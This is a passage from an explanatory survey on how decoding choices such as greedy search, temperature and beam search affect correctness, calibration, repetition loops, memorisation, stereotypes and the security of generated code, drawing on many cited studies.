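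Zhang and colleagues also found where the base model's token probabilities go wrong. They generated answers with Qwen3-4B-Base and compared its most probable next token at each position with that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they inserted the trained model's token. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. In a control, they kept the trained model's usual opening word but otherwise inserted the base model's top token wherever the models differed, and accuracy reached only 14.7%.

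In this case, at the positions that mattered most, a less probable token was better than the base model's most probable one. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) likewise traces the difference between ordinary and power sampling mainly to a few clusters of uncertain decision points. At these points, sharpening helps only if it favours the right continuations.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions with two options each. It gives the more likely option a probability of 0.9 on 50 questions and 0.6 on the other 50. Always choosing the more likely option, which is called greedy decoding, gets about 45 + 30 = 75 questions right. Drawing answers at random with the model's own probabilities gets 67 right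 on average, because it sometimes selects the less likely option. In this example, more probable answers are more often correct, as is popularly expected, and greedy decoding is the best policy.

Now suppose further training raises the two probabilities to 0.99 and 0.95 without changing which options the model prefers. Greedy decoding still gets 75 right, but the average confidence is now 97%, so the model is badly overconfident. It continues to do better on the questions where it is more confident. A miscalibrated model can therefore show a positive correlation between confidence and correctness across questions. This may explain why Zenn and Geiping found more consistent correlations in post-trained models than in base models, which partly surprised them. Random sampling from the overconfident model gets about 74 questions right, so greedy decoding adds only about one.

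According to Zenn and Geiping, an early study by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that language models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice and two-option questions. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report then became the standard reference for how post-training can damage calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI for the finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that both Kadavath's group and OpenAI observed that such training can "collapse" a model's output distribution, as in the example's jump from 0.6 to 0.95.

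Later work qualifies this history. *Mapping from Meaning* compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Varying the wording did little to improve the base model's calibration, which suggests that it was already well calibrated on each wording. The chat model's answers depended more on how a question was phrased. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, so they could not show whether the format itself caused the models' poor calibration. The format seems to be part of the cause, because *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

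Post-training can improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) rewards a model based on differences in its token-level confidence. This improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice tests without reducing accuracy.

The evidence is less favourable for code. According to Zenn and Geiping, Spiess and colleagues found in 2025 that code models are generally poorly calibrated, though they also showed ways to improve calibration. A program's high probability is therefore weak evidence that it works.

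With longer answers, a model can also split an answer's probability among many wordings, as with the harmful answers in the previous section. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore groups completions by meaning and adds up their probabilities. Its theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated over these groups if it can, in effect, predict its own distribution of answers before writing the first token. That is plausible for a simple factual question but less so for a problem that takes a page of working. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule it out. Even when a model is calibrated over meanings, that justifies picking the most probable answer, which may not be the answer in the single most probable completion.

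### From correctness to safety

A correct answer can be unsafe. A program can pass all its tests and contain a security flaw, and accurate instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous than mistaken ones. An improvement on MATH500 is therefore no evidence that the same decoding method lowers the unsafe rate, and the near-zero correlations within questions don't show that it leaves that rate unchanged.

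The reasoning about levels does carry over to safety, because it holds for any property of a completion. Suppose a company finds that, across all users' prompts, its model's most probable completions are also the safest. The reason could be that harmless prompts get more predictable replies. To learn whether sharpening would help, the company would have to compare the probabilities of safe and unsafe completions of the same prompt, for the kinds of prompts it cares about.

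Prompt B in the previous section is a counterexample to the hypothesis that sharpening helps where a model is already mostly safe. That hypothesis is a reasonable extension of the finding that probability is more informative about correctness where a model is already accurate.

Of the six benchmarks, IFEval is perhaps the closest to a safety test, since it checks whether a completion obeys explicit rules. Base and post-trained models also differed most clearly on IFEval, where correlations across prompts were negative for base models and small but positive for post-trained models. If the same pattern holds for safety rules, a result for a base model may not apply to the post-trained version that users see.

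Ji and colleagues warn that their sampler could strengthen hazardous knowledge or bias in a base model as effectively as it strengthens mathematical reasoning, because it has no outside check on what it amplifies. They recommend using it only on models that have already undergone safety filtering or instruction tuning.

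## What the single most probable text looks like

The most probable text a model can produce is often text that few people would write. Depending on the model and the task, a thorough search for it may return an empty output, an endlessly repeated phrase, or the most conventional answer. Empty and repetitive outputs are mostly useless rather than harmful. Conventional text reads well, so its errors are easier to miss, and it can include stereotypes or passages copied from the training data.

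### Empty translations

Beam search only approximates the most probable output, but Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact one for a translation model. Adding tokens can only lower a sequence's probability, so their search can drop a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete translation found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences and compared the German translations with those from ordinary search using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better).

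| Search | Missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that their model's most probable German translation was empty for just over half of the sentences. Greedy decoding and beam search gave decent translations only because they so often failed to find the most probable one. The researchers conclude, unhappily, that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

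Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to ending the text at once, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. Random sampling would return the empty translation about once in 10,000 attempts, while exact search would return it every time. The problem is worst for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

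The most probable text is poor here mainly because it is too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on about half of the test set, against 37.0 for beam search, so the most probable text of the right length was good. The bias toward short text was also weaker in a larger translation model, where 25.8% of the most probable translations were empty. It hasn't disappeared from newer language models, though, as the very short completions from Talwar and colleagues' fine-tuned base model showed.

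An empty answer passes almost any safety check, since it contains no security flaw, no insult and no false claim. A decoding setting can therefore lower the unsafe rate just by producing more empty answers.

### Repetition

In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The last column below gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, calculated from the perplexities they report.

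| Source of text | Repetitive | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 0.67 |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 28.94% | 0.68 |
| Top-k (k = 40) at T = 0.7 | 8.86% | 0.29 |
| Top-p (p = 0.95) | 0.36% | 0.08 |
| Human authors | 0.28% | 0.08 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 0.04 |

Beam search looks better than greedy decoding in this table, but Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams repeat less mainly because they produce shorter texts. With 64 or more beams, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the prompt, so strong search produced an empty continuation, as it did in translation.

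A model learns from its training text that a phrase that has just appeared several times will probably appear again. Holtzman and colleagues found that for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones, the probability of the phrase rose with each repetition. After a few repetitions, each further token of the phrase barely lowers the probability of the whole text, whereas starting a new sentence would mean choosing among many words, none very probable.

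Human ratings confirm that very probable text is poor. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 texts spanning a wide range of sequence probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one at −14 soon began copying the prompt. Their main experiments used texts of exactly 30 tokens, for which the turning point corresponds to a mean token probability of about 0.14. The exact figure means little with so few texts, but it shows that ratings can start to fall at a fairly low probability.

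Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues also tried to use the rising part of the curve by sampling from the power distribution over whole texts and discarding everything above the turning point. This still did poorly against ordinary token-by-token methods, so removing the degenerate texts was not enough to make sharpening worthwhile in open-ended writing.

### Probable text and typical text

Aboulalaâ uses a biased coin to explain why the mode looks so strange. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence almost never comes up, and a typical sequence has around ten tails. Each sequence with around ten tails is less probable than 100 heads, but there are so many of them that together they account for almost all the probability.

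If a coin is biased toward heads, the most probable sequence of flips contains no tails, although nearly every typical sequence contains some. Similarly, the most probable text can leave out whatever is in the minority at each step, even if most texts contain some of it. What is left out may be a rare typing error, which is no loss, or an unusual but necessary warning.

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) tested whether people prefer text of typical probability. For each prompt, they estimated the average log-probability of the model's own samples, then compared it with that of texts human judges had ranked. Human-written stories and the best-ranked model stories clustered around the average. The worst-ranked model stories tended to be much more probable. This was preliminary work on English stories and news summaries, using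 models that are now old. The judges rated qualities such as fluency and naturalness, not safety.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so ordinary writing repeatedly departs from the most predictable word. If that is right, the most probable text under a better model of human writing still won't resemble human writing.

### Reasoning models that loop

Loops became less common as models grew and their instruction data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models AIME problems at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same long phrase (a 30-gram) at least 20 times.

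Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperature, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, the rate was 76% with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, whose answers it had learned from, looped in 4%. Loops were also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

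A student model that copied its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning, and they explain how such errors can cause a loop. Suppose that at one point in a solution the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate a known fact the other 30%. The student hasn't learned which of five possible steps is correct, so it gives each of them 14%. Restating the fact is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, which makes it the most probable action. Greedy decoding restates the fact, returns to the same decision and restates the fact again.

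This is the same problem as in prompt B, where the good completions together held most of the probability but the single most probable one was bad. Pipis and colleagues reproduced it with a small model that had to find its way through a graph with five branches. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while guessing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. In a version of the task whose training examples included some exploration of wrong branches, sampling at T = 1 got the model out of loops without correcting the probabilities that caused them. It succeeded in 72% of cases, but its paths were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

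Truncation can make a loop impossible to leave. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show that the chance of a loop repeating once more is the product of its tokens' probabilities under the decoding method in use. If a loop has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, pure sampling completes another copy with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it usually escapes soon. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the loop's token at every position, because that token alone exceeds the threshold. The chance of another copy is then 100%, and the text repeats until it reaches the length limit.

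In Chen and Wang's tests on repeated phrases, top-p at 0.9 locked between 71% and 100% of the phrases in this way, while pure sampling locked none. A lower temperature makes locking more likely. With T = 0.7 applied before top-p, a token needs an original probability of only about 0.82 to exclude all the others. Structured output, such as lists and data records, is especially prone to loops. Under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured generations and in no prose generations.

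Penalizing repeated text can break loops, but may also damage legitimate repetition. One popular penalty, DRY, lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Chen and Wang's alternative, which counts how often the same continuation has already occurred, kept the original accuracy, and only one of 1,800 structured generations ran to the length limit.

Larger commercial models also loop, though much less often. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi. With extended reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Neither commercial model looped on the 2025 AIME problems, and both have since had several successors. Raising the temperature reduced loops in open models,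 but loops of digits persisted even at T = 1.

### Training can reverse the effect of temperature

How often a model loops at low temperature depends on its training. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, describes a method that finds the token where a loop begins, then trains the model to make plausible alternatives more probable at that position while leaving most other probabilities nearly unchanged. This training reduced Qwen3.5-4B's loop rate under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%.

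With the loops gone, the model scored best at near-greedy settings and worse as the temperature approached 1. Liquid AI infers that high temperature may have seemed to help reasoning largely because it avoided loops. The company was testing its own method on two small models, but a second developer has since repeated the main result on a larger scale.

*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives loop rates for six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. On average, they looped in 13.8% of generations before this training and 1.2% after it. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8% of generations at T = 0.1 and 7.7% at T = 0.6. Afterwards, its rate rose slightly with temperature but stayed between 1.1% and 1.9% at every temperature tested. This reversal of the temperature trend occurred in all six models. The test prompts came from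 the same public datasets as the training prompts, although the two sets did not overlap, so the reduction in looping may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

Some loops occur because the model lacks a fact, which no change to repetition can supply. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model that generated thousands of tokens trying to recall the title of one television episode. Edits that suppressed exact repetition often turned such loops into endless self-correction in varied wording.

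Loops matter for safety mainly because a single looping step can stall an agent's whole task and because loops can distort safety tests. Suppose 20% of a model's finished answers are unsafe at any temperature. At a high temperature, all 100 answers in a test finish, and 20 are unsafe. At a low temperature, 30 loop without finishing, and 14 of the other 70 are unsafe. The unsafe rate across all 100 falls from 20% to 14%, even though the finished answers are no safer.

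### The pull towards probable answers

Probable text can also be fluent and wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 tasks with a single correct answer, so how probable the answer was as English should not have mattered. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

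The errors could look natural. In one case the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Someone who didn't know the cipher would have no reason to doubt it. The same pull towards probable text could lead a model to repeat a popular misconception instead of a fact, or a common coding mistake instead of a less common secure pattern.

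These results from McCoy and colleagues show that a wrong answer can gain probability just by being ordinary text. If it becomes the most probable answer, sharpening will make the error more frequent. The results don't show that greedy decoding made GPT-4 less accurate, because the study varied the task and the correct answer, not the decoding setting.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and models trained to reason do better. The same group's follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), found large improvements in OpenAI's o1, which was still more accurate when the correct answer was probable. Working through a cipher letter by letter can make an improbable answer probable before the model writes it.

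### Memorised text

McCoy and colleagues also list memorisation among the effects of training a model to predict text. When a passage occurs many times in the training data, the rest of it can become the most probable continuation of its opening. This is harmless for a proverb, but not for someone's address or a long extract from a copyrighted book.

The standard test for memorisation is to prompt the model with the opening of a training passage, decode greedily and check whether the output matches the rest word for word. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this test is unreliable, because real users usually get sampled text. Two invented passages, each with 50 tokens left to reproduce, show how greedy decoding and sampling can differ. In one, the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99.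 In the other, the probabilities are the same except at one position, where the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.1.

| Chance of an exact copy | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens at 0.99 | 61% | 99% | 100% |
| One token at 0.4 | 24% | 38% | 0% |

The table assumes that the remaining 0.01 at each of the other positions belongs to a single wrong token. Greedy decoding always reproduces the first passage and never the second. A tester who used only greedy decoding would count the second passage as not memorised, although about a quarter of samples contain it in full. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes both passages more likely to be reproduced, so sharpening the distribution does not always protect the second one.

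Hayes and colleagues instead measure the chance that at least one of several samples contains the passage. If a single sample does so with probability q, the chance for n independent samples is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For the second passage at T = 1, ten samples have a 94% chance of producing it at least once. In a service with many users, a passage that rarely appears in any one answer may still appear often overall. A greedy test measures what one user would see under greedy decoding, while repeated sampling comes closer to measuring what the model can produce.

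Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied the probabilistic approach to whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost completely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. The largest models had not memorised most of the books tested, and results varied widely between models. The test prompts each model with real text from the book, so it measures what the model has stored rather than how often ordinary requests would reproduce it.

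### Stereotypes

Search can amplify a stereotype even if the model's probabilities match its training data exactly. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English often has to choose between them. Suppose the context doesn't indicate which is right, and a model translating a sentence about an engineer gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3. Sampling produces "he" 70% of the time. At T = 0.5 the share rises to 84%, and greedy decoding produces "he" every time, just as it always produces heads for the biased coin.

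Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared search with sampling in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*. They found that search skewed the distribution of gendered pronouns, and they identified search as one source of a bias already known in translation systems. Switching to sampling, however, would have lowered scores on the usual measures of translation quality.

Sampling reproduces any bias in the model's probabilities. If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.95 for engineers, sampling will return "he" about 95% of the time. Sharpening doesn't always favour the stereotype, because post-training can change which option is most probable. If a post-trained model gives "they" the highest probability whenever the gender is unknown, greedy decoding will write "they" every time, while sampling will still sometimes return "he".

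## Insecure code and invented software packages

GitHub Copilot ranks its suggestions by probability, so Pearce and colleagues could directly compare probable code with secure code. They prompted it with 89 unfinished programs and discarded duplicates and completions that would not compile, which left 1,689 completed programs. The top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable for 39.33% of the prompts, and 40.73% of all the completed programs were vulnerable. With only 89 top-ranked suggestions, the first figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the 1.4-point gap is no evidence that the ranking favoured secure code.

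The scenarios belong to three experiments, and the effect of the ranking differed between them:

| Experiment | Scenarios | Top-ranked suggestion vulnerable | All programs vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 kinds of weakness, in C and Python | 54 | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| One database task, with small changes to the prompt | 17 | 23.5% | 37.3% |
| Hardware designs in the language Verilog | 18 | 38.9% | 28.3% |

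The second and third experiments are too small for their differences to mean much. The first is larger, and its results can be checked scenario by scenario. Of its 54 scenarios, 20 had mostly vulnerable options, 33 had mostly safe ones, and one was evenly split. The top-ranked option was vulnerable in 16 of the 20 and seven of the 33. Choosing an option at random would have given about 16 and eight. So within a scenario, Copilot's score had almost no connection with security. Zenn and Geiping later found much the same for probability and correctness outside MATH500.

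In one scenario, the task is to write C code that turns three random numbers into text. Copilot's top suggestion (score 0.841) reserves 32 characters for each number and fills them with sprintf, a standard function that doesn't check whether the text fits. The code looks ordinary and usually works, but a number of this type can need 47 characters plus an end marker, so the program can write past the space it reserved. Nine of the 19 options for this scenario had the same kind of flaw.

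The comparison between top-ranked and other suggestions is weaker evidence about decoding than it first appears. The researchers removed duplicates, so a program that Copilot would write 20 times in 25 attempts counts the same as one it would write once. The share of vulnerable programs therefore doesn't measure how often sampling would produce one. Pearce and colleagues also point out that the score used for ranking has no formal definition, that they had too few samples per scenario for firm statistical conclusions, and that real projects give the model more context than their short scenarios do. CodeQL, the scanner that judged most of the programs, could also make mistakes.

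Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python part of the first experiment with a newer version of Copilot. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to their abstract (their introduction gives 35.35% and 25.06%). The new version didn't display scores even with the option to show them switched on, so they couldn't check whether more probable suggestions were safer.

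Part of the improvement comes from a change in what counted as vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues marked a program as vulnerable if it protected stored passwords with a weak hashing algorithm, while Majdinasab and colleagues ignored the algorithm's strength. In one password scenario, the number of vulnerable programs fell from 18 of 20 to 0 of 10. Other scenarios got worse under the new version. In one that asks for code to read YAML data from an untrusted source, the number rose from 5 of 19 to 17 of 22.

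### Why insecure code can be probable

The simplest explanation is that insecure code is common in the public code that models learn from. Pearce and colleagues suggest that Copilot reproduces a bug more often if the bug is more visible in open-source projects, though they warn against drawing conclusions about the quality of GitHub's code as a whole. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse and colleagues (2023) looked at places in real programs where a developer had made a one-line mistake and later fixed it. Codex, the model behind Copilot, and similar models reproduced the known mistake up to twice as often as the known fix. These were ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, but models can learn common security flaws in the same way.

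Old code adds to the problem. Programmers once considered the hashing algorithm MD5 good enough for protecting passwords, and later a single round of the stronger SHA-256, but neither was adequate by 2021. Unmaintained projects still contain both, and Copilot kept suggesting them. When the researchers added a line importing bcrypt, a modern password-hashing tool, only 5 of Copilot's 21 options were vulnerable, but the top-ranked one was among them, the same pattern as in prompt B.

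Many flaws are omissions, like the missing check in the shopping-list program. In C, a request for memory can fail, so a program should check that it succeeded before using the memory. In one scenario, the code requests memory for a record about a person, and Copilot has to fill in the record. All 24 of its options skipped the check, and the top one scored 0.96, higher than any safe suggestion in the experiment. Ranking the options differently would not have helped, because none of them was safe.

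The database experiment shows that the surrounding code matters even more than general habit. Its task is open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers enter their own database commands because the program pastes users' text straight into a command. With the original prompt, 6 of Copilot's 25 programs were vulnerable. The researchers then added another database function to the same file. When that function was written safely, none of 18 programs was vulnerable, and when it contained the flaw, 17 of 18 were. Copilot's scores rose in both cases. A high score meant that the suggestion matched the rest of the file, whether or not that code was secure.

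So when a model extends old software, the more consistently insecure the existing code is, the more likely an insecure continuation becomes, and the less sharpening helps. Comments were a poor remedy, because adding one that said an SQL injection flaw had been fixed raised the number of vulnerable programs from 6 to 12 of 25, though the top-ranked suggestion stayed safe.

### Code that is secure and also works

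A program that contains only comments passes a security check, just as an empty answer does. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) found such programs in the output of SVEN, a version of the small code model CodeGen trained further to write secure code.

They also object to removing duplicates. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, the usual score is 50%, because the nine copies count as one program, although a developer would get a secure program one time in ten. Their measure, secure-pass@1, is the share of all completions that pass both a security check and a set of unit tests. It weights each program by how often the decoding method produces it, and it comes closer to what a user experiences.

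The test has 91 prompts covering 34 kinds of weakness in C, C++ and Python. Fu and colleagues used it to compare nucleus sampling (T = 0.4, p = 0.95) with beam sampling. Beam sampling keeps 25 partial programs, as beam search does, but draws the extensions at random according to their probabilities. Its secure-pass@1 was higher than nucleus sampling's on six open models and about the same on a seventh.

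Most of that gain came from code that worked more often. An earlier round of the same study, with 23 prompts, gives the parts separately:

| Model and method | Correct | Secure, among correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, nucleus | 66.7% | 59.5% | 43.2% |
| CodeGen, beam sampling | 86.2% | 66.9% | 63.7% |
| SVEN, nucleus | 55.6% | 80.0% | 47.5% |
| SVEN, beam sampling | 71.6% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
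| StarCoder2, nucleus | 81.5% | 66.6% | 52.5% |
| StarCoder2, beam sampling | 85.8% | 66.8% | 65.7% |

(The first two columns don't multiply to the third because the second is an average over prompts and counts a prompt with no correct program as zero.) For SVEN, beam sampling made correct programs less likely to be secure, but the combined score still rose by 15 points because many more programs worked. In the full 91-prompt test, the older measure, which ignores correctness, rose under beam sampling for three open models and fell for four. The choice of decoding method clearly affects how much usable code a model writes, but its effect on security alone had no consistent direction.

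The study gives less evidence on greedy decoding and ordinary beam search, which would test the popular expectation most directly. Fu and colleagues write that sampling-based methods did better than deterministic ones, and that beam search often returned incorrect or vulnerable code. They attribute this to deterministic methods producing only one output per prompt, which leaves no alternative if that output is vulnerable. They don't publish scores for greedy decoding or beam search, so readers can't judge how large the difference was.

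### Forcing the less probable option

If the secure program is improbable, one remedy is to stop relying on the model's preference. Fu and colleagues do this with constrained decoding, in which a person lists phrases that the program must or must not contain. For the program with the three random numbers, the required phrase is "snprintf", a version of the function that respects a length limit, and the forbidden phrase is "sprintf". For reading an entry from a list, the requirement is a template for a line that checks whether the position lies within the list. The method then works as follows:

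1. It starts each step with a fixed number of partial programs, the beams.
2. It extends them by sampling the next token, but blocks any token that would lead to a forbidden phrase.
3. It also makes extra copies in which it forces in the next token of a required phrase, however improbable that token is.
4. It sorts all the candidates into groups by how much of the required text they already contain, and keeps the most probable ones from each group.

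The grouping in the last step makes the method work. Suppose the model gives "sprintf" a probability of 0.8 at some point and "snprintf" 0.1. In ordinary beam search, the beams with "snprintf" start at an eighth of the probability of those with "sprintf" and may soon drop out. With separate groups, the search ranks them only against beams that have made the same progress, so it keeps them long enough to become complete programs.

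On the full test, constrained decoding raised CodeGen's secure-pass@1 to 51.3%. SVEN, with special security training and beam sampling but no constraints, reached 36.3%. The best result was 60.9%, for CodeLlama-34B. GPT-4 with nucleus sampling scored 47.5%, but the comparison is uneven because the constraints contain part of the answer and GPT-4 ran without them. Still, the result shows that small models could often write the secure version but assigned it too little probability.

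The method requires someone to know which weakness to expect and write the phrases by hand, although Fu and colleagues think an undergraduate course in security is enough preparation. Many outputs also fail to satisfy the constraints, so the program has to keep generating until enough of them do. In the round with 23 prompts, StarCoder2 never satisfied the constraints on five prompts, and constrained decoding did no better than beam sampling overall.

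Requiring a phrase doesn't guarantee security either, because the phrase can appear in the wrong place. A check that a memory request succeeded is useless if it comes after the program has used the memory. Fu and colleagues had this problem with MuCoLa, a method that adjusts all the tokens of a text together instead of writing from left to right. On StarCoder2, 82% of MuCoLa's correct programs were secure, the highest figure for that model, but only 52% of its programs were correct.

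### What temperature does to security

*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) ran its main tests at a temperature of 0, partly because the usual advice is to use a low temperature for code. Studies that varied the temperature have had conflicting results on whether a lower one makes the code more secure.

*DeepGuard* (2026), which introduces a way of training models to write secure code, supports the recommendation. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the share of programs from its version of Seed-Coder-8B that were both correct and secure by 11.77%. The paper's explanation is that a lower temperature keeps the model away from improbable continuations, which it describes as often vulnerable. But correctness also rose, so we can't tell from the combined figure how much of the gain was in security. DeepGuard's training had also already pushed the model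 towards secure code. If that training made secure programs the probable ones, the covariance identity predicts that lowering the temperature would help.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*. They gave eight older code models 81 prompts at six temperatures and counted the programs that compiled and passed three security scanners. Before any extra training, the average share across the eight models rose from 33% at T = 0 to 68% at T = 1. The share rose in every model, including from 36% to 80% in CodeGen2 16B.

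Lee and colleagues infer that deterministic decoding amplifies the insecure patterns in the training data, while sampling sometimes produces the rarer secure ones. That could happen on prompts where the most probable program is unsafe, but there would have to be a great many such prompts to double the share of secure code. Their measure allows other explanations. It counts a program that doesn't compile as not secure, and small models tend to repeat themselves under greedy decoding, which can leave a program unfinished. It also doesn't test whether a program does what the prompt asked, so an off-task program can pass. Lee and colleagues report that the effect remained when they controlled for compilation and when they repeated key experiments with different random seeds.

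Some of their figures are also inconsistent. Each temperature contributed 81 programs, so a model's overall score should equal the average of its six scores. For CodeGen2 16B that average is 62%, but the reported overall score is 67%. After one kind of extra training, the same model's average and overall score differ by more than nine points. These discrepancies are too small to eliminate the effect of temperature, but they make its exact size uncertain.

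The largest recent comparison found almost no effect. Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a report for the security consultancy IOActive, tested 20 models at five temperatures. The prompts read like everyday requests from a developer and never mention security. Automatic detectors gave each program two points if it was secure, one if its protection was incomplete and none if it was vulnerable. These are the scores for four of the models, as a percentage of the maximum, with the average of all 20 calculated from the report's table:

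| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (15B) | 62.9 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.9 | 59.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 55.8 | 55.2 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| Average of 20 models | 58.0 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

No model's score varied by more than about three points across the five temperatures, yet Flood concludes that temperature is "a security parameter" and lists the best setting for each model. Scores varied more when the temperature stayed the same. Flood ran every model five times at T = 1, and the gap between a model's best and worst run averaged 6.65 points, compared with 1.6 points between its best and worst temperatures. For a single model, then, chance could easily produce the differences between temperatures.

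The comparison is loose. The models averaged between 59% and 77% in the repeated runs, mostly well above their scores in the temperature test, so the two tests can't have used the same prompts in the same way. If the repeated runs used fewer prompts, their scores would also vary more. A more basic problem is that the list of best settings contradicts the scores. It gives T = 0 as the best setting for GPT-5.2, with a score of 65.51%, but in the table of scores T = 0 is tied for that model's worst, at 59.3%. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B appears in the list twice, with different best temperatures.

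There may still be a small effect across models. Seventeen of the 20 models scored higher at T = 1 than at T = 0, two scored lower and one stayed the same. That is more one-sided than chance would usually produce, though the results aren't 20 independent tests because the models all answered the same prompts. The average gain is 0.6 points, contrary to the popular expectation. A developer would gain far more from a different tool. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when Flood used it directly and 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex application, and adding security instructions raised that to 83.8%.

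Scores for single prompts can also vary widely when the average is stable. In about a third of the individual tests, the score varied by more than five points between the five runs, and in 13.8% of them it went from full marks to zero. One such test requires code that reads XML, a data format in which a malicious file can make the program open other files. The model switched that feature off in some runs and left it on in others. At T = 0, nearly everyone who gave the same model this prompt would get the same version, whether or not it was secure.

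*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B with prompts that ranged from well specified to careless, and used three language models to judge whether the code was vulnerable. Changing the temperature changed how many programs were vulnerable, but the wording of the prompt had a more consistent effect, with careless prompts leading to more vulnerable code at every temperature.

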